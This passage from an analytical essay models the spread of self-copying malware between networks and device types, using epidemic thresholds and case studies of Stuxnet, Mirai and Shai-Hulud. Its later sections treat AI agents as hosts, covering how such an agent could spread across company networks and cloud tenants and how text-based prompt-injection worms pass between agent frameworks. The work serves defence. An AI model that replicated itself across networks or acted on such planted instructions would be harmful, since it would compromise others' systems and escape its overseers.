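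An analyst should check a ranking of controls, like an estimate of R0, against many plausible matrices. In the four-type example, cloud accounts (0.34) rank only slightly above rented GPUs (0.30), so modest errors in the entries could reverse their order. It would take much larger errors to move decentralized nodes (0.07) to the top of the ranking, before costs are considered.

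## Adding separate networks and the threshold for spread between them

The next-generation matrix assumes that uninfected hosts of every type remain plentiful, but in a small network they can run out. A worm with an R0 of 1.5 could spread through a company's thousand machines, run out of new ones to infect and disappear without reaching another company. Epidemiologists call each partly separate population a patch, and a set of linked patches a metapopulation.

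According to *Metapopulation epidemic models with heterogeneous mixing and travel behaviour*, an infection with an R0 above 1 can still fail to spread between patches, because infected hosts may not travel before the local outbreak ends or too few may arrive elsewhere to start a new one. Spread between patches therefore has its own threshold, the global invasion threshold R*. This is the expected number of new patches that one affected patch seeds while affected patches are still rare, and it must be above 1 for the infection to keep reaching new patches.

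### Deriving R* for equal patches

In *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern*, Colizza and Vespignani (2007) derive R* in three steps for patches of equal size, each linked to k others.

The first step is to calculate m, the average number of infectious arrivals that one outbreak sends along each link. Suppose each machine stays infected for ten days and cannot be infected again once cleaned. With an R0 of 1.5, an outbreak eventually infects about 583 of the 1,000 machines, for a total of 5,830 machine-days of infection. If the worm infects one machine in a given neighbouring network per 10,000 machine-days, m is about 0.58.

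The second step is to find the chance that these m arrivals start an outbreak. With constant rates, the line from a single arrival dies out with probability 1/R0, or two thirds for this worm. All m lines die out with probability R0⁻ᵐ, so the neighbour has an outbreak with probability 1 − R0⁻ᵐ.

Third, count the neighbours that can still be affected. One of the k neighbours sent the infection and has already had its outbreak, which leaves k − 1. Hence

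R* ≈ (k − 1)(1 − R0⁻ᵐ).

For networks with six links each and an R0 of 1.5, the results are:

| Arrivals per link (m) | Chance that a neighbour has an outbreak | R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 70% | 3.52 |
| 6 | 91% | 4.56 |

R* reaches 1 when m is about 0.55. At that point only one outside infection occurs for every 177 infected machines.

### What the formula assumes

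All patches have the same size, number of links and R0, and copies act independently. Each outbreak has to end. If cleaned machines could be infected again, the worm could persist in a network and keep sending out copies, so Colizza and Vespignani expect such infections to reach other patches eventually. A network might also become vulnerable again after its outbreak, for example if its owner restored old software. Its neighbours could then reinfect it, and all six links would count instead of five. When m is 0.5, that change alone raises R* from 0.92 to 1.10.

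The formula treats every link as carrying exactly the average number of arrivals. When m is 0.5, most links would carry none and a few would carry two or more, and the extra arrivals would be partly redundant. If arrivals occur independently at random, the chance of an outbreak is 1 − exp[−m(1 − 1/R0)]. R* is then 0.77 when m is 0.5 and 0.91 when m is 0.6, and the threshold value of m rises from 0.55 to about 0.67. The simple formula therefore slightly overestimates spread between networks.

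Colizza and Vespignani also give a shorter version of the formula that replaces 1 − R0⁻ᵐ with m(R0 − 1). It is accurate only when R0 is close to 1. In the example where m is 0.5, it gives an R* of 1.25 instead of 0.92, which is wrongly above the threshold of 1.

An R* above 1 does not guarantee widespread infection. At an R* of 1.08, about four in five chains of affected networks that start with an outbreak in a first network would eventually die out. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* treats R* above 1 as a condition for long-term persistence when many patches are affected at the start. In a very few of its simulations, disease persisted even with R* below 1, possibly because the simulations were too short.

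### Patch size, movement and length of infection

Cross and colleagues, who developed R* for animals and people living in groups (2005, 2007), pointed out that R0 alone is a poor guide to spread between groups. Colizza and Vespignani agree that the length of infection and the movement of hosts matter as much as R0. Patch size matters too, because m is proportional to patch size, length of infection and host movement.

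If the networks with an m of 0.5 each had 2,000 machines instead of 1,000, and each infected machine caused as many outside infections as before, m would double and R* would rise from 0.92 to 1.67. If instead the infected lifetime rose from ten days to fifty while R0 stayed at 1.5, m would rise to 2.5 and R* to about 3.2. A slow replicator can therefore cross between networks more easily than a fast one with the same R0, if both send copies outside at the same daily rate.

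Local transmission affects R* twice, because it determines both how many copies leave a network during an outbreak and how likely each one is to take hold elsewhere. If defenders cut infections inside each network by 13 per cent, R0 would fall from 1.5 to 1.3, and an R* of 1.08 would fall to 0.54. Blocking movement alone would achieve the same result only if they cut movement between networks by 53 per cent.

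In a model of livestock herds, *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* finds that R* peaks at an intermediate rate of movement and then declines towards 1. When animals move very often, an infected one tends to leave before infecting many others in the herd. But the share of infected herds keeps rising with movement, so a lower R* can accompany a more widespread disease. Software that copies itself stays on its old host, so this decline need not occur in computer networks.

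### Two levels of mixing

Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, studied populations in which people infect members of their own group easily and anyone else in the population occasionally. Their threshold is

R* = μ × RG,

where μ is the mean size of a local outbreak started by a randomly chosen person, and RG is the number of infections each person causes through contacts across the whole population. The household reproduction number is the version for small groups. In large groups, μ can be enormous.

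In one example, each group has 1,000 people, and each infected person initially infects about three others in the group and one through wider contacts. Local outbreaks, including ones that die out early, infect about 900 people on average, so R*, which counts infected groups, is about 900. The ordinary R0, which counts infected people, is about 4. Because R* is so large, wider contacts could become hundreds of times rarer without stopping the spread between groups.

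The best way to vaccinate such a population depends on whether coverage brings each group below its own threshold. Suppose 80 per cent of people receive a vaccine that gives full protection:

| Who receives the vaccine | Mean local outbreak | Infections through wider contacts | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in 80% of groups | 900 | 0.2 | 180 |
| 80% of people in every group | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

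Vaccinating whole groups leaves the other groups as vulnerable as before. Spreading vaccination evenly across groups reduces local spread to 0.6 infections per person, so local outbreaks stay small. But Ball and colleagues also show that a few gaps can undo the benefit. If coverage is only 50 per cent in one group out of a hundred, R* goes back above 1. An outbreak in a poorly covered group infects about 170 people on average, which is enough to make up for how rarely the infection reaches such a group.

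For computer networks, this favours protecting most machines in every network over protecting some networks completely. An average level of protection across an industry can also hide the networks that keep an outbreak going.

### Unequal connections

Real patches differ greatly in how many links they have. In *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2008), R* for R0 close to 1 is proportional to

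(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩²,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. If every patch has six links, this factor is 30/36, or 0.83. If 90 per cent of patches have three links and 10 per cent have 33, the average is still six, but the factor is 111/36, or 3.08. R* is therefore 3.7 times as high. Infections reach the well-connected patches more often, and those patches pass them on to more neighbours. In this model, the well-connected patches also have larger populations.

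Colizza and Vespignani find, using figures for modern transport networks, that even a tenfold reduction in travel would not bring R* below 1. They caution that a precise calculation would need a more realistic model of how people travel. The table for equal patches shows why a large cut may achieve little. Halving m from 6 to 3 reduces R* only from 4.56 to 3.52, because several arrivals were reaching each neighbour when one might have been enough. Bringing R* down to 1 would require cutting m from 6 by about 91 per cent.

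Isolating the best-connected patches can work better than reducing all movement equally. In the example with 3 and 33 links, suppose defenders completely isolate the 10 per cent of patches that have 33 links. If links join patches at random, 55 per cent of the remaining patches' links led to the isolated patches. A newly affected patch then has an average of 0.9 working links to further patches, so R* is below 1 however large m is.

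### Closing links after an outbreak begins

Travel restrictions during epidemics have often come too late. *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (Borgs, Huang and Zhao, 2025) proves, for an infection that starts in one of two communities, that by the time the outbreak is noticeable in the first, the second already has enough infections to sustain its own. A travel ban then barely changes the final number of cases, but reducing transmission within the second community can still prevent a large outbreak there.

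Their result assumes enough travel to carry many infections between the communities. If m is small, a travel ban can still help even if it starts only after an outbreak is noticed. Suppose defenders cut a network's links once the worm has infected 50 of its 1,000 machines, when only about 6 per cent of the machine-days of infection have passed. If m would have been 0.6 without the cut, cutting the links reduces it to about 0.03. If m would have been 60, about 3.4 copies have already reached each neighbour, and the chance of an outbreak there is 75 per cent.

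Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that includes undetected cases. Screening travellers before departure cannot by itself protect a community whose reproduction number is above 1, because recently infected people pass the test. Quarantine after arrival works only if it is strict and starts early. Waiting for a local case almost always means acting too late, so the decision to act should be based on surveillance in the place exporting the infection. A company would make the same mistake if it disconnected a supplier only after finding the worm on its own machines.

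Arino and colleagues note that some places used travel controls successfully against COVID-19. Nunavut, in northern Canada, required travellers to quarantine for two weeks in hotels further south before entering, and reported no cases until nine months into the pandemic. The Canadian regions where such measures worked were isolated and had few entry points. Where an infection is already spreading locally, moderate travel restrictions mostly delay spread. In *A resident-traveller model for global aspects of vaccination* (2026), halving travel barely changes the number of paralytic cases after one year.

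### When a patch belongs in the next-generation matrix

Each patch can have its own row and column in K. *Spotting Epidemic Keystones by R0 Sensitivity Analysis* does this for local populations in the Tokyo metropolitan area. Whether this is enough depends mainly on whether an infection can spread inside one patch alone.

If the local reproduction number is below 1 in every patch, local chains are short and rarely run out of hosts, so K gives the right threshold for all but very small patches. K also includes spread that no patch can sustain alone but several can sustain together, as can happen with host types. Travel by people differs from copying because someone who leaves a town stops infecting others there. In *A metapopulation model for the spread of cholera* (2025), the disease dies out if every patch has a local reproduction number below 1, regardless of movement between patches.

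If the local reproduction number is above 1, K cannot show whether the infection will spread between patches. At the threshold m of 0.55, each infected machine in the six-link example infects 1.5 machines in its own network and about 0.006 elsewhere, so the dominant eigenvalue of K is 1.506, compared with 1.5 if there were no links. Both values correctly indicate growth in the first network, but not whether the worm will leave it.

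Simulating the average number of infections in each patch does not solve the problem. When m is 0.5, such a simulation puts half an infected machine in the neighbouring network, where it grows into a full outbreak. Colizza and Vespignani call this a common error. The separate threshold is needed when movements are few, patches are finite and outbreaks are short. If m is 10, an outbreak in the neighbouring network is about 98 per cent likely, and the averages are a reasonable guide.

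An analyst can also combine the two methods, using K for the host types inside a patch and R* for spread between patches. The chance that an arriving copy starts a lasting outbreak then depends on the type of host it reaches, so a separate value for each type replaces the single value of 1 − 1/R0. In a large patch with all four host types, the example matrix and constant rates, a copy that arrives on a rented GPU starts a lasting outbreak about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for one that arrives on a decentralized node.

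### Company networks, cloud tenants and providers

A useful patch for an AI agent is a set of hosts among which it can spread much more easily than it can to hosts outside. There are at least three natural choices:

| Patch | Possible links to other patches | What could end a local outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Supplier connections, remote-access accounts, laptops used at several sites | Cleaning and security updates |
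| Cloud tenant (one customer's separate part of a provider's service) | Reused keys, permissions granted to other tenants | Suspension, new keys |
| Provider | Customers who keep keys for several providers | A sweep across the whole service |

No published measurements of m for AI agents appear to exist. The 33-machine worm test used a fully connected network, which is a single patch. Measuring m would require several networks with realistic barriers between them, and only connections that led to a working copy in another network would count.

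Some infected machines only visit a patch. *Balancing Mobility Behaviors to avoid Global epidemics from Local Outbreaks* (2024) models travellers who return home, and bases the chance of an outbreak on how many local people they infect rather than how many travellers arrive. By the same logic, if a contractor's infected laptop connects to a company's network for an afternoon, the chance of an outbreak there should depend on how many of the company's machines it infects.

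### Segmentation and shared credentials

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and restricting the connections between them. If it lowers m from 0.6 to 0.5 in the six-link example, R* falls from 1.08 to 0.92, even though the worm can still infect most of any segment it reaches. If m starts at 6, segmentation would have to block more than nine tenths of the infections between segments to bring R* below 1.

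Smaller segments also limit how many infected machines can send out copies. Suppose each infected machine causes an average of 0.01 infections in other segments, each in a different segment. In segments of 1,000 machines, an outbreak infects 583 machines and a third of the infections it causes in other segments start new outbreaks, so R* is 583 × 0.01/3, or about 1.9. In segments of 100 machines, R* is about 0.2. The benefit is smaller if dividing the network turns many internal connections into links between segments, because each infected machine then causes more infections in other segments.

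A shared administrator password can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose R* is 0.92 without the password, and each affected network has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a password that opens 200 other networks. If the agent uses it to start outbreaks in all of them, the password adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 to R*, raising it to about 2.9. But 99 out of 100 outbreaks would look the same as they would without the password, so an estimate based on a few dozen past outbreaks could easily still be 0.92.

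A central service that can install software on every customer's machines creates the same risk. One break-in can send copies to every network on the same day, so the resulting infections are not independent, and the number of ordinary links between the networks matters little. Analysts can treat all the networks that one password or service can open as a single patch, or simulate the compromise of that password or service as a separate event. Defenders can restore some separation by giving each network its own passwords and limiting how many networks the service can change at once.

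## Testing the method on malware that crosses device types

Malware that has moved between kinds of device gives a chance to check next-generation matrices against real outbreaks. A fair test would have four steps:

1. Choose the device types before looking at how the outbreak developed.
2. Estimate K and the removal rates from data that predate the outbreak or come from its first days.
3. Forecast the later number of new infections in each type.
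4. Compare the forecast with what happened, and with the forecast of a model that has only one type.

Correctly predicting the total would be weak evidence, because very different matrices can produce the same totals, as in the earlier server and laptop cases. The effect of defenders cleaning up one device type is harder to predict by luck.

No published study appears to have carried out all four steps for malware on several device types. There are partial tests with one type of host, models of several device types, and a few outbreaks with good records.

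### Models with data and models with several device types

Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *E-UDE*, trained a model on the first quarter of a record of Code Red, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of internet hosts in 2001. On the other three quarters, the model's output had a correlation of 0.964 with the data. However, one of the model's inputs is a smoothed version of the observed series, so the result isn't a true forecast. The model also has only one type of host.

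*Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) fits a one-type model to a year of data from an antivirus company. The model allows for two common methods of infection, and the fit indicates which one a given piece of malware uses. The predicted and actual numbers of infected machines had a rank correlation of 0.84, so the model put the outbreaks in roughly the right order of size. However, the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too large.

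*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* reviews two models that couple different devices. Zhu and colleagues (2012) modeled computers and removable drives, where only the computers can become immune. Guillén and del Rey (2018) included carriers, devices whose operating system the malware does not target, such as iPhones that hold Android malware. The review mentions no comparison of either model with a real outbreak.

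A drive does not run a working copy, so by the definition used so far it is a route between hosts. It can still be useful to give drives their own row and column. With computers first,

K = [a b; c 0],

where a is the number of computers that one computer infects over networks, c is the number of drives that it infects, and b is the number of computers that one drive infects. The zero is there because drives cannot infect each other directly. If a is below 1, the malware can spread when a + bc is above 1. A carrier device likewise matters to R0 only if it passes the malware on.

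### Phone viruses and market share

Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, asked why no major phone virus had yet appeared. They took calling patterns and users' approximate locations from a phone company's billing records and simulated viruses that spread in two ways. A Bluetooth virus infected phones within 10 metres. A message virus sent itself to every number in the phone's address book two minutes after infection.

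Each virus runs on just one operating system, so both routes spread it only among devices of one type. Phones with other systems have a row and column of zeros in K, so K reduces to a single number to which both routes contribute.

The message route had a threshold at a market share of 9.5 per cent of all phones. Below it, an operating system's users formed many small groups with no address-book links between them, and a message virus could not leave the group where it started. If the links are otherwise random, this threshold means that a newly infected phone has about 1/0.095, or 10.5, further contacts. The message route then contributes 10.5 times the market share to K. The largest system had a share of about 3 per cent in 2009, which gives a contribution of about 0.32.

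The Bluetooth contribution has no finite value, because infected phones in the simulation never recover. At a market share of 1 per cent, a Bluetooth virus took several months to reach every vulnerable phone, while at 30 per cent it reached 99.8 per cent of them within a week. CommWarrior, a real virus released in 2005, spread by both Bluetooth and messages. In the simulations, a virus of this kind spread mainly by messages at first at a 15 per cent market share, and almost entirely by Bluetooth at 1 per cent.

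Wang and colleagues predicted that phone viruses would become a serious threat once an operating system's market share passed the threshold. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reports that some systems were gaining large market shares but that nobody had noticed a real outbreak. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the model assumes that every vulnerable phone that receives a copy becomes infected. If one recipient in ten opened the message, the threshold would rise from 9.5 to 95 per cent.

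The threshold also depends on how the virus finds targets. In *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (2010), viruses that try random phone numbers can spread widely even when the market share is too low for them to do so through address books alone. At a 3 per cent share, if each infected phone reached 34 random phones, it would infect 34 × 0.03 = 1.02 of them on average.

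The contact data came from real records made before any outbreak, as a fair test requires, but there was no outbreak to compare with the forecast.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that spread among Windows computers in order to sabotage programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the security company revised in February 2011, describes how it moved through local networks, removable drives and the project files that engineers use to program controllers. When it reached a suitable Windows computer, it altered the code on the controllers attached to it. The dossier describes no route from a controller back to a computer. With Windows computers first,

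K = [w 0; c 0],

and R0 is simply w. The bridge to controllers was a one-way spillover, however many controllers each computer altered. (The altered controllers did not run a full copy of the worm, so they are not infected hosts in the strict sense either.)

The size of w is unknown, although Stuxnet left unusually good evidence of who infected whom. Each copy carried a dated list of the computers that it and its ancestors had infected. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones in five organizations. The chains had few branches, and most computers appeared to infect only one other.

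Most of that pattern probably comes from the sampling. One sample shows only its own line of ancestors, in which every computer infects exactly one more. A branch appears only if investigators also recover a sample from another line that shares an ancestor. Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected hosts by 29 September 2010, so the traced infections are at most about 12 per cent of the total. Any infection tree averages just under one infection per computer, so the average in this tree cannot be used to estimate w either.

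An analyst could have read some limits on K from the worm's code, without any data on the outbreak. Stuxnet deleted itself from a removable drive after the drive had infected three computers, so b in the matrix for computers and drives could not exceed 3. On computers without a network connection, a is zero, and the worm could sustain itself only if each computer infected more than a third of a drive on average. Stuxnet also copied itself to drives only while the infection was less than 21 days old.

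According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an earlier version of the worm replicated only through engineering project files, which people carried on drives or shared by other means such as email. The worm ran when someone opened an infected project in the engineering software, so ordinary office computers were not suitable hosts. Later versions could infect them, which added a host type and many more possible chains of infection.

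Stuxnet also shows how unreliable a forecast from one introduction can be. The March 2010 version started from a single infected computer and caused about 8,300 of the traced infections, or 69 per cent. The April version was almost identical and started from five computers. Anyone who treated the March introduction as typical would have forecast about 41,000 traced infections from the April version, but all nine other introductions together produced only about 3,700. Symantec suggests that the March computer may have been in a less secure department, or that the samples were unrepresentative. The April version also had less time to spread before Stuxnet was discovered in June, and chance alone can cause large differences between introductions.

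Symantec began tracking infected computers on 20 July 2010, more than a year after the first known infection, by monitoring their connections to the attackers' servers. On 22 August, new reports from Iran stopped, although about 60 per cent of infected hosts were there. Symantec thinks Iran had probably blocked the connections. A forecast of a decline in Iran would therefore have seemed correct even if the worm was still spreading there.

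### The Windows program that spread Mirai

*New(ish) Mirai Spreader Poses New Risks*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that an older malicious program for Windows had gained the ability to install the botnet Mirai on Linux devices if it could guess their passwords. Kaspersky first observed it doing so in January 2017. The article rejects the idea that Mirai itself had jumped from Linux devices to Windows, correcting news reports from early 2017 that described the botnet as moving between Windows computers and connected devices such as cameras.

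The Windows program also spread its own code, and Mirai spread among devices as before. With Windows computers first,

K = [w 0; b d].

The zero in the upper right means that R0 is the larger of w and d, whatever the value of b. As far as these reports show, the devices never infected Windows computers, so this was another one-way spillover. None of the other three entries has a published value, although d was presumably above 1 when Mirai was growing rapidly in 2016.

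The bridge could still increase the number of infected devices. Suppose defenders had reduced d to 0.8, so that Mirai was dying out among devices, and each infected Windows computer infected 0.5 devices on average. Each of those devices would start a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 devices, so every Windows infection would add 2.5 device infections. According to Securelist, some vulnerable Windows servers also face the internet while having access to cameras and recorders on private networks. The Windows program could therefore introduce Mirai to networks it could not reach before.

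The known scale was small. Kaspersky counted attacks on about 500 systems in 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Advanced Windows botnet spreads Mirai malware*, and SC Magazine's *Mirai evolves as Windows-based spreader is discovered on 500 systems* adds that defences blocked them. We cannot tell from a count of blocked attacks how many devices each infected computer went on to infect.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

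The Shai-Hulud worm spread in 2025 through npm, a public library of JavaScript software. When a machine installed a poisoned package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found the keys of someone who maintained other packages, it published poisoned versions of those packages, which other machines then installed. The November version could poison up to 100 packages per victim, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*.

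With machines first and packages second,

K = [0 m; p 0],

where m is the number of machines that one poisoned package infects and p is the number of packages that one infected machine poisons. This is a closed loop, like the one between people and mosquitoes. Only the machines count as hosts, so the reproduction number is the cycle value mp, not its square root.

The first wave began on 14 September. VerSprite's *NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports over 180 poisoned packages on 16 September and over 500 on 18 September. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, still gave the number as over 500 on 23 September. If the number had kept multiplying at the earlier rate, it would have reached about 6,400 by then. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem*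 (2025) also gave a figure of over 500 on 29 September, although it said that the count was still rising. The early increase may partly reflect how quickly researchers were finding packages that the worm had already poisoned.

A larger wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, followed on 24 November. It was unusually visible because it published each victim's stolen data in new repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports about 1,000 new repositories every half hour and around 700 poisoned packages. The security company Wiz later identified more than 12,000 infected machines and 29,000 repositories (*Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*). Counting repositories therefore overstates the number of infected machines by a factor of about 2.4.

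The ratios of these totals can't be used to estimate K. Dividing 12,000 machines by 700 packages gives an m of about 17, and dividing 700 packages by 12,000 machines gives a p of about 0.058. Their product would be 1 for any totals, because the second ratio is the reciprocal of the first.

Individual packages and machines also differ greatly from these averages. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) attributes over 60 per cent of infections to two packages. If that share applies to all 12,000 machines, those two infected about 3,600 machines each, while the others infected about 7 each. Developers' own machines made up 23 per cent of infections. Many of the rest were on servers that build and test software automatically, which can pass on the worm only if they hold keys for publishing packages. If each machine with such keys poisoned 20 packages, 35 of the 12,000 machines would have been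 enough to poison all 700. A useful matrix would therefore need at least two types of machine and two types of package, and nobody appears to have published the entries.

By 11:46 UTC on 24 November, npm and the maintainers of several major packages had removed the poisoned versions, which interrupted the package half of the cycle. New repositories fell from more than 25,000 on the first day to between 100 and 200 per day. This fits the prediction that interrupting one half of an alternating cycle is enough to stop it. It is not a strong test of the matrix, because a one-type model would also predict a collapse once the main sources of infection were removed.

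The remaining infections continued at a nearly constant rate for a month. Wiz traced most of them to a poisoned extension for code editors, which came from a separate library called OpenVSX:

| Source of infection | What ended it | Time until removal | Share of the later infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages on npm | Removal by maintainers and npm | Hours | None directly |
| Stored copies in companies' own libraries and on machines | Deletion by each owner | Up to several weeks | About 5% |
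| Editor extension | A clean version with a higher number, on 24 December | About a month | Over 90% |

OpenVSX had withdrawn the extension on 26 November, but code editors that already had it kept it, because the only version available had a lower version number. When the maintainers published a clean version with a higher number, the editors updated automatically, and by 29 December only a handful of new repositories appeared each day.

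Wiz saw no active spread of the worm within OpenVSX, so the extension infected machines, but those machines did not poison more extensions. In a matrix with a third type for extensions, the extension row would be zero and would add nothing to R0. The extension acted as an outside source of infections, so the steady number of new infections does not mean that R0 was close to 1. Matsuoka likewise treats a poisoned release that reaches many AI agents at once as an outside event, separate from the matrix.

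### Worms that pass between AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 examined worms made of text. An agent reads an instruction, stores it and passes it to other agents that are already running. The hosts here are agents, which could be grouped into types by the model they use or by their framework, the software that gives them memory and tools.

*AgentWorm* (2026) reports R0 values from 2.0 to 4.2 for agents based on different models. It multiplies the measured success rate of an attack, 40 to 84 per cent, by an assumed five contacts. These values count infections per cycle of interaction, not per infected lifetime. With an assumed 5 per cent chance of recovery per cycle, the paper gives values of 21 to 32. The success rates are useful for estimating K, but the number of contacts and the recovery rate are guesses. If half the agents used the most vulnerable model and half the least vulnerable,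 and success depended only on the recipient, the per-cycle value would be the average of the two, 3.1.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports on actual chains of infection in 12 large simulated communities of agents. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. The average then fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce. The median time between an agent's infection and those it caused was 10 steps, which mainly reflects how often the simulation gave each agent a turn. The experimenters inferred who infected whom from timing, so some links may be wrong.

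Among agents infected by step 30, 43 per cent infected no other agent, and the top 20 per cent caused 62 per cent of infections. The paper suggests screening what the most widely read agents share, which may well help because an agent's position in the network affected how far the infection spread. But the two percentages are not evidence of a core group, because the identical machines in the earlier worm example produced almost the same percentages by chance alone.

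The clearest evidence of spread between types comes from *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026). Zha and Wang used their own accounts to test three widely used agent frameworks, which they do not name. In each framework, a single message infected a chain of three agents with no further human action. A fourth chain crossed from one framework to another. The three diagonal entries of K are therefore above zero, and so is at least one off-diagonal entry. Each chain includes at most two transmissions between agents, too few to estimate the size of the entries. Zha and Wang do not report an infection returning to the first framework, so it is unknown whether the worm can spread back to it.

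They also tried removing permissions in one framework. Without permission to send messages, an infected agent stayed infected but could not infect others, which would set its column of K to zero. Without permission to write files, the worm still spread but did not persist in the agent. That would shorten the infected lifetime and reduce the entries in the agent's column by an amount that depends on how many messages it sends before the instruction disappears from its memory.
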